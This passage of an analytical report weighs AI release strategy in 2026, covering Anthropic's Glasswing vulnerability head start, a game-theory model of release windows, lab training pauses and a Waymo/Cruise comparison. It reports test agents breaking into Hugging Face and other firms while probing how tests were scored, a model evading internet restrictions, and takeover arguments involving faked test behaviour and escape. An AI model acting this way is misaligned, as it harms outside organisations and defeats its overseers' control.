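Progress was now limited by how quickly people could deal with the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that owned their code repaired flaws much faster. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, repaired more than 2,100 in three weeks. The strength of the model therefore seems to have mattered less than whether people had the time and authority to fix the flaws it found.

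Anthropic's figures also need some discounting. In late August, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's summary with its detailed ledger. The summary listed 421 repairs, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, could find only 202 in the ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Anthropic later discovered that many of its reports were duplicates and removed them from the November totals.

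### How soon rivals caught up

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, gave independent evidence of how large Anthropic's lead was. AISI's first test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found the model a step up from earlier ones. But on 30 April, about three weeks after the Glasswing announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start was "disappearing faster than expected".

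A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Anthropic therefore still had some lead, though ten attempts are too few to measure it. The simulated networks had no active defences, and the attacker began with access to them, so these scores do not show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

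On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A single rival could still arrive in a few weeks, which would be enough to end a monopoly. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 by early June, so customers could use a model of roughly this class within two months of the Glasswing announcement. How much this helped attackers depends on how well the model refused malicious requests. An open-weight model would have shortened the head start far more.

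Some sceptics think the speed with which other developers caught up undermines the project. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* quotes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions for the first few weeks. It doesn't show that a general release of Mythos Preview in April would have been harmless, because GPT-5.5 came later, with its own safeguards, after some of the repairs had been made.

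### Whether the head start prevented harm

There seems to be no independent estimate of the harm that Glasswing prevented. The closest evidence is a count of the flaws that attackers exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 published flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws published in that period. Of the 126 published flaws that he attributed to Glasswing, attackers had exploited one.

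If 1.3 per cent of the 629 open-source flaws repaired by November would otherwise have been exploited, the repairs prevented about eight from being exploited. This estimate is very rough and could easily be much too low, partly because it leaves out repairs that the partners made to their own products. It also counts all flaws equally, though one flaw in software that billions of devices use can matter more than hundreds of others. Most importantly, the 1.3 per cent is based on attackers who mostly did not have a model like Mythos Preview, while the head start was meant to prepare for attackers who do.

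Attacks had not surged by the middle of 2026. In the first half of the year, the number of flaws newly known to be used by attackers was 10 per cent higher than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks online threats, found that most attacks involving AI still used it to supplement existing methods. This evidence is equally consistent with a successful head start and an exaggerated threat.

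### Doubts about Anthropic's reasons

The security expert Bruce Schneier suspected that publicity was a major reason for the limited release, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that year, so it stood to benefit from the publicity.

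AISI's results count against the idea that the danger was only advertising, but they do not directly answer Schneier. His claim was about finding flaws, while AISI's simulations mainly test whether a model can carry out an attack. Anthropic itself accepts that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws. Willison (2026) took the opposite view from Schneier on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

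Cost could also explain the restriction. Once their free use ran out, partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve such a large model to everyone, keeping it off the market cost the company little. But a company that only wanted to ration an expensive model could have charged more and sold it to anyone. Outsiders cannot tell how much cost influenced the decision. The question matters mainly for predicting whether Anthropic would also restrict a model that was cheap to run.

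Other critics accept that Anthropic meant well but think it chose wrongly. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on a blog connected with the AI Futures Project, argues that Mythos should have been released soon after its training. The essay considers the risk of catastrophe from models at this level quite low and argues that a release to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public one. Its larger concern is the growing gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can see.

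The same author concedes that a long head start might be the best protection against misuse in the near term. But a developer would need the discipline to keep holding models back, at great expense. The public might also face the sudden jump in capability that iterative deployment is meant to avoid.

### A mathematical model of the head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues try to calculate how long a head start should last. Their model has three players. A lab moves first and commits to a window of *W* weeks. A defender gets the new AI at once, and an attacker gets it *W* weeks later, on general release. The lab can also set *W* to zero, so that both get it on the same day, or impose an embargo, so that neither gets it.

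The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks. Each can attempt one step a week.

1. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out. Users then install it gradually, and everyone is protected after about nine weeks.
2. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Once a repair is out, the attacker can instead study it to work out which flaw it fixes.
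3. Each week that the attacker uses a working attack, the damage is proportional to the share of users who have not installed the repair.

A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview gives an attacker a 31 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26 per cent chance of building an attack on it. Together, the two steps take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same arithmetic to a single flaw under each kind of release. Players without Mythos Preview use the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

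| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready after | Repair sent out after | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving a new model to both sides speeds up the attacker more than the defender. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' models is what protects the defender. When they gave both sides each new model from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender was hardly better off.

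The lab chooses *W* to maximise

*D*(*W*) − *cW*,

where *D* is the defender's welfare (a negative number, since the defender always suffers some damage) and *c* is the cost to the lab of each week's delay. One unit is the damage that an attack does in a week when nobody has installed a repair. With two flaws and *c* at 0.05, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It saves the defender 3.48 units compared with an immediate general release and costs the lab 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. Keeping the model from the attacker for all 48 weeks would save about 3.75 units, so the second 24 weeks would cost another 1.2 and save less than 0.3.

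A higher cost of delay makes the best window shorter, and if the cost is high enough, the lab's best choice is to release the model to everybody at once. A bigger jump in capability makes the window longer, because each week without the new model holds the attacker back more. The researchers assume that the lab cares about the defender's losses as well as its own costs. They acknowledge that a real company that cared less about those losses would choose a shorter window than society would want.

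Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to estimate the weekly probabilities behind these results, which nobody has measured. They gave it test results for each AI model, had it play five security experts, and averaged the estimates. When they varied the estimates to reflect disagreement among the simulated experts, some head start was still best in 80 to 95 per cent of trials. The best length is much less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview falls from 24 weeks to 12, and real software has thousands of flaws. The researchers also had to choose a value for the cost of delay, since no public data exist.

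The model's biggest weakness as a guide to Glasswing is that it leaves out rival labs. A 24-week window starting on 7 April would have lasted until late September, but GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests in April, so Anthropic could not have given defenders 24 weeks alone with this capability. The model is more useful on repairs. In the model, the defender's losses depend most on how quickly the defender can write and test a repair, which fits what happened to the open-source maintainers. A developer with only a few weeks' lead might do more good by paying people to make repairs than by finding more flaws.

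### Blocking access for everyone, or only to dangerous abilities

In June 2026 Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the American government soon issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both. This resembled the embargo in *The Oracle's Gambit*. It may have kept the models from attackers, but defenders also lost access, so nobody could use the models to make repairs in the meantime. The suspension did not last, and by October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals whose credentials it had checked.

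OpenAI sold a restricted version of its model during the head start. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a launch that began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

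Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it transferred the Glasswing partners to a Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, in which approved defenders get its best models with fewer requests blocked. This lets a developer earn money from ordinary customers while defenders keep an advantage. It works only if attackers can't get around the refusals or pose as defenders, and only until somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model, which may take just a few months.

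## Risks that arise before any commercial release

A developer that keeps a model away from customers and attackers can still use it for its own work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, which it called Model 2. Staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks, and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

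Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was specialised for internal work, because it was dangerous, or because selling it would speed up rivals. Any of these would be a good reason not to sell it, but not selling it does not limit what it does inside Anthropic.

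Internal use matters most when the model helps to build its successor. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reports. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of the company, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the estimate.

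When AI development is faster, the same release delay creates a larger internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between the models a company's staff use and the models the public can use. Suppose a company's models improve by one unit a month and it releases each model four months after its staff start using it. The public is then four units behind the staff. If the models improve twice as fast, the same delay leaves the public eight units behind.

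### What can go wrong inside a developer

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers relied too much on tests just before release. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, staff can misuse it, and the model may act against its developer's wishes while people use it for research. METR wanted developers to look for dangerous abilities earlier and tell outsiders more about the models they use internally.

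Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described two main dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). AI that automates research could improve so quickly inside a company that people lose control of it, and a small group could gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, limit who can use the strongest models and for what, and share information with governments.

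Delaying general release does little to reduce these risks. It may even make theft more attractive, since a thief gains more from a model that nobody can buy. Delaying pretraining does reduce the risk of theft, because the new model does not yet exist.

### The case against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project's circle, argues that a developer should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. The essay describes this view as tentative and bases it on a simplified account of how an AI might take over the world.

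1. A developer uses an AI internally to help build a more capable one.
2. It releases the more capable AI. If that AI has both the wish and the ability to take over, it does so. Otherwise the developer uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

An AI that does the research to develop its successor shapes the successor's goals before release, even though any catastrophe would happen afterwards. If the first AI had bad goals and did most of the research, the successor probably has them too, and a test just before release comes too late to change them.

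The developer could still refuse to release the second AI. The author gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. A sufficiently capable AI might fake good behaviour in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. The AI's usefulness and competition would push the developer towards release. The AI might also escape, or somebody might steal it and release it.

This argument is stronger the more of the research the AI does. If people still choose the training data and check the results, they have many chances to notice a fault before it passes to the next model. METR found that this was still mostly the case at Anthropic. The argument therefore applies less to 2026 models than to ones that can do AI research with little help, though Anthropic has warned investors that new models might inherit faults from the models that helped build them.

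A reader of the essay questioned its focus on takeover after release and guessed that a takeover from inside the company was much more likely. The author thinks an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside than after release. If the reader is right, delaying release is by itself even less useful than the author believes.

#### What release would add

The author expects public release to help society understand AI and react to it in time. It would also give many people, rather than a few, access to strong models and let outside safety researchers study them. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the author would prefer companies to release each model publicly before using it for that research.

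If a developer releases a model to customers before using it internally, customers may be the first to encounter its faults. OpenAI's staff used its long-running model before any customer had access, and found that it evaded barriers. Internal use can help a developer assess a model, but one view is that it would be better to try the model first in settings where mistakes matter less than in AI research.

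#### Misuse and help for rivals

Misuse is the most obvious objection. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, but finds the effect unclear over one to five years and thinks delay is probably harmful in the long run, because society would have learned less about the models. The balance may also depend on the type of danger. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much. A developer could therefore release a model with those refusals instead of withholding it.

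The author thinks the biggest disadvantage of release may be that it speeds up other developers' AI research. Rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers, which makes dangerous AI arrive sooner and reduces the leading developer's lead. Safeguards might block some of this use, and Anthropic has begun trying to block it. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, but doesn't estimate the benefits or the harm. This is probably the essay's weakest point, since rivals seem to learn a great deal from released models.

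The author also concedes that delaying release might be a useful step towards delaying internal use. This seems to fit events later in 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some releases and some training within weeks of each other. But the release delays may not have led to the training delays, because the same accidents gave both companies reasons to do both.

#### Rules that apply at release

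Many legal duties begin when a model is released to the public. The essay lists requirements in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and raises the concern that such rules delay release without slowing internal use. SB 53 is a partial exception, because it also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The essay raises a similar concern about making developers liable for substantial harm, since a model that only staff use rarely harms anyone who could sue.

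### Accidents during tests in 2026

Four developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Date reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
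| Anthropic | 30 July | A review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude models had broken into three organisations |
| Meta | 5 August | A Muse model got onto the internet during a test by the security company Irregular and hacked another company |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May |

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest. After a brief investigation of its own, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

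A later commercial release would not have prevented this attack, because the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, not serving customers. OpenAI could have prevented the harm by containing the agents properly or by delaying the test until it could. An earlier limited release might conceivably have helped if Hugging Face had used the same model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, but nobody can say whether it would have found the one the agents exploited in time.

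Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests that it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that harmful code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Selling the models later would not have made the victims safer, and the internal model was not for sale.

The commercial release date could still matter indirectly. A company hurrying towards a launch may set up its tests carelessly, and a delay gives it time to set them up properly. But if it runs more tests in the same faulty environment, it creates more danger. Three organisations were breached in 141,000 runs, or one for every 47,000. At that rate, doubling the number of runs would double the expected number of victims. If runs were independent, a developer that first tried 10,000 runs would have an 81 per cent chance of seeing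 no breach.

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* says the intrusions since July have had no significant consequences so far. These intrusions are stronger evidence that developers lacked control over their tests than that the models of 2026 could cause a catastrophe.

Harm from testing can also stay hidden for months. Google disclosed its breaches four months after they happened, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Unlike a product's customers, who can complain publicly, the victim of a test may not know that an AI was responsible. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently say whose agents they were.

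### OpenAI's pauses

After these accidents, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed several stages of development that come before a sale and held back some releases. The table lists the terms of each hold.

| Hold | Length | Work in the meantime | Test for ending it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some post-training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Strengthening controls and security | OpenAI's decision | METR examined the attack, but not the restart |
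| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced | Safety and security work | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | None reported |
| OpenAI, September: general release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | None reported for this model | None announced | None reported |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security, alignment and monitoring | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress in January | None reported for the dates or the decision to resume |
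| Anthropic, November: general release of some models | Open-ended | Better detection and prevention of misuse | A higher standard of protection against misuse | None reported |
| Anthropic, November: use of each new frontier model to build stronger ones | 14 days | Safety research with the model | The end of the 14 days | None reported |

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The company announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The pause came at the right stage to make some difference to the models themselves, but two weeks is very short for research that has to be done in sequence, and is better suited to repairing security or adding monitoring.

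Brockman said OpenAI paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and used the engineers to secure its systems with the help of AI models, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. This is a substantial effort, and it is more informative than a delayed launch date because we know who had time for the extra work. But the figure comes from OpenAI and counts projects, which can differ greatly in size.

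In a post on 14 September, Altman wrote that the industry's earlier safety policies had focused on deploying finished models rather than on what happens during development. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that his company, OpenAI, now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capability substantially. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to begin.

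Six days later, another safeguard failed when a model in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it do things such as browse the web or run programs.

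The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The internet access is the more likely trigger, because Lotz (2026) also gives it as the cause in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In both cases, models acted outside the limits their developer had set.

This pause went further than any other hold in the table because it covered testing and internal use as well as training. It stopped the kinds of activity in which the year's accidents had happened. It also made some safety work harder, because researchers have to let an agent use tools to learn how it behaves with them. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said in November that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar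 standards.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, while OpenAI was still dealing with these problems. The company had planned to release the model in October but halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports.

The decision probably protected customers from the model's tendency to go beyond what it was authorised to do, a fault like the ones that had already harmed outside organisations. It did less to protect anyone from the model's use inside OpenAI, where the same fault could do more damage than in a customer's chat window if staff gave the model access to code, computers and other models. Only the wider pause or OpenAI's internal controls could protect against that.

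### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. In his essay he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out.

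#### The work done during the delay

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This took staff away from capability work as well as adding them to safety work, so it had a larger effect than hiring 100 new people would have had.

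Anthropic also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Repairs are better evidence than staff numbers, but the count does not show how many were serious. Anthropic had fixed them by 30 November, when most of the six weeks were probably still to come, so it would have made many of the repairs without the delay.

Other changes could matter more in the long run. Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing some outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It was improving its pretraining data and the simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Before using major new algorithms in training, it also began checking whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor. These are sensible uses of a hold on pretraining, because a secure cluster protects a model and better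 data can shape it from the start.

#### How much time the delay gains

Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and development. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote to Amodei's essay, which says this will recover part of the lost time but far from all of it. If the smaller experiments recovered a quarter of the six weeks, for example, the next model would arrive four and a half weeks late.

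Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Comparing the delay with those leads is a fair way to measure the commercial sacrifice, but the gain in safety may be much smaller. In Gan's main example, stopping capability progress for the first six weeks reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 70 per cent. Gan's inputs are guesses, and Anthropic has not stopped capability progress completely, but the calculation suggests that six weeks is a short time for safety work.

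Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This is better than a fixed date, because the company might learn in December that its security is worse than it thought. But it leaves the decision to executives who also have compute contracts to pay for, and they have not published a standard that would let outsiders predict what they will decide.

#### Whether general releases stopped

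Scripps News reported a pause on general releases without exceptions, but other press accounts are narrower. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic delayed releasing some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* and Tech Trenches also report delays to some launches. The narrower description is therefore probably correct.

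Delaying the training of Anthropic's next model can narrow the gap between the models its staff use and those its customers use, because staff stay at their current level for longer and customers have time to catch up. Delaying the release of existing models stops customers from catching up. If releases are delayed for longer than training is, the gap could grow, which *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against. Anthropic might still be right to accept a larger gap if the risk of misuse is serious enough.

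#### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and other kinds of safety can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in research to increase capabilities.

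The wait slows research by less than its full length, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *D* days costs

*D*(1 − 1/*k*)

days of research at the new speed. If the new model is 20 per cent better for this purpose, 14 days of waiting costs a little over two days and 90 days costs 15. If it doubles the speed of research, the costs are 7 and 45 days. The wait therefore costs a developer little when models improve gradually and a lot when one model is far better than the last, which is also when caution is most useful.

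The other purpose of waiting is to find faults before they can affect a successor model, and two weeks is a short time to do that. A 60-day wait would have been barely long enough to find the dangerous capabilities that were discovered two months into GPT-4's testing, if someone had been looking for them.

The rule also needs a clear line between safety research and capability research. Training with human feedback was both, and a better way to find faults in code could make a model both more secure and more capable. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself where that line falls, and that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

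### Who can check a hold before release

A company can exaggerate a delay to pretraining more easily than a delay to release, because customers can see whether a model is on sale but not when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's delay, noting that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin.

The best evidence that the delay was real, which the same critic found, is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. It disclosed that Anthropic had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to make the model harder to steal. This is strong evidence because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before it sold shares to the public, although Amodei's essay appeared afterward. It doesn't show whether the original date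 was realistic or what standard Anthropic will use to resume.

The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider added the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could provide a better check. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit them, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with some. An evaluator with enough access could confirm when a training run starts, whether staff obey the 14-day rule and whether the security work is finished. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect their trade secrets. METR's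 experience with redactions at Anthropic suggests he is at least partly right.

#### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

OpenAI published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and Brockman proposed that companies share limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, but they did not announce a new hold. A company would have to prove its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold of capability, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. Shared standards would also keep a cautious lab from losing ground to a careless one.

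The essay suggests perplexity as the most promising basis for the thresholds, together with other tests, according to Free Press Journal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of log *p*).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction and usually a more capable model.

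A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before anybody has used the model for work, so it could trigger a hold much earlier than a test of the finished product. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text rather than whether it behaves dangerously, and post-training or better tools can make a model far more effective without improving its perplexity. Companies would also have to use the same text and divide it into tokens the same way for their figures to be comparable.

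The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. One current method is to read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Business Today reports that Brockman expects this method to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. If he is right, a developer may have to pause at such a threshold for much longer than six weeks, because it would need a new way to monitor its models, not just more staff to use the old one.

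OpenAI promised to publish its progress on perplexity, but its proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcing body, as Tech Trenches notes. Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step, according to Mathur. Anthropic did not need any regulator's approval to delay, and will not need it to begin training in January.

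## Evidence from driverless cars and medicines

A company needs a regulator's approval to run driverless taxis in California or sell a new medicine in the United States. Both fields also have years of injury data, so researchers can compare the real outcomes of faster and slower releases.

### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo and Cruise both wanted to run driverless taxis. Waymo began as a Google project, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, still owns it. General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. Waymo's dates in the table come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

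| | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2009 | 2013 |
| First public driverless service with fares | 2020, Phoenix | 2022, San Francisco |
| Years of work before that | 11 | 9 |
| Next cities | San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin in 2024 | Phoenix and Austin in 2022, Houston in 2023 |

Waymo and Cruise prepared for similar lengths of time but differed more in how fast they grew afterwards. Waymo stayed in one city for about two years, while Cruise was in four within about 16 months. GM, which owned most of Cruise, had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the company to halve its San Francisco fleet.

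On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, partly because the company's first account left out the dragging.

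A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a deliberate plan to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. A month later GM stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

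Cruise's cars probably crashed more often than Waymo's. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For 2023, they counted about 38 such crashes for Cruise's driverless cars and 16 for Waymo's. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise because it did not publish comparable mileage. But at Waymo's 2023 San Francisco rate of 2.44 per million miles, Cruise would have had to drive nearly 16 million miles to have 38 crashes, and it claimed only about 5 million driverless miles in its whole history.

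### Waymo's crash rates

The latest peer-reviewed figures are in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano. They cover 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with people driving similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places, Waymo had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes that inflated an airbag. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent fewer that inflated an airbag (76 to 98).

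Waymo employees did that study, so an independent one by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is a useful check, though it has not yet been peer reviewed. It compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate divided by people's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
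| All that a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Running into the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The result for cyclists is based on three crashes, so Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. The result has become clearer with more driving. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured cyclists in 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, and estimates that human drivers would have had 46 over the same distance.

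Estimates of these benefits depend on some debatable choices. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, almost six times the figure that Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. But across all cities, both methods show about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. Some of that reduction arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside who could be injured.

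*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the latest cars with modern safety aids, so newer vehicles don't seem to explain the difference.

Waymo drove 50 million miles without a fatal crash, but such crashes are too rare for this to show whether its cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as they were would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

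### Waymo's failures on freeways and near school buses

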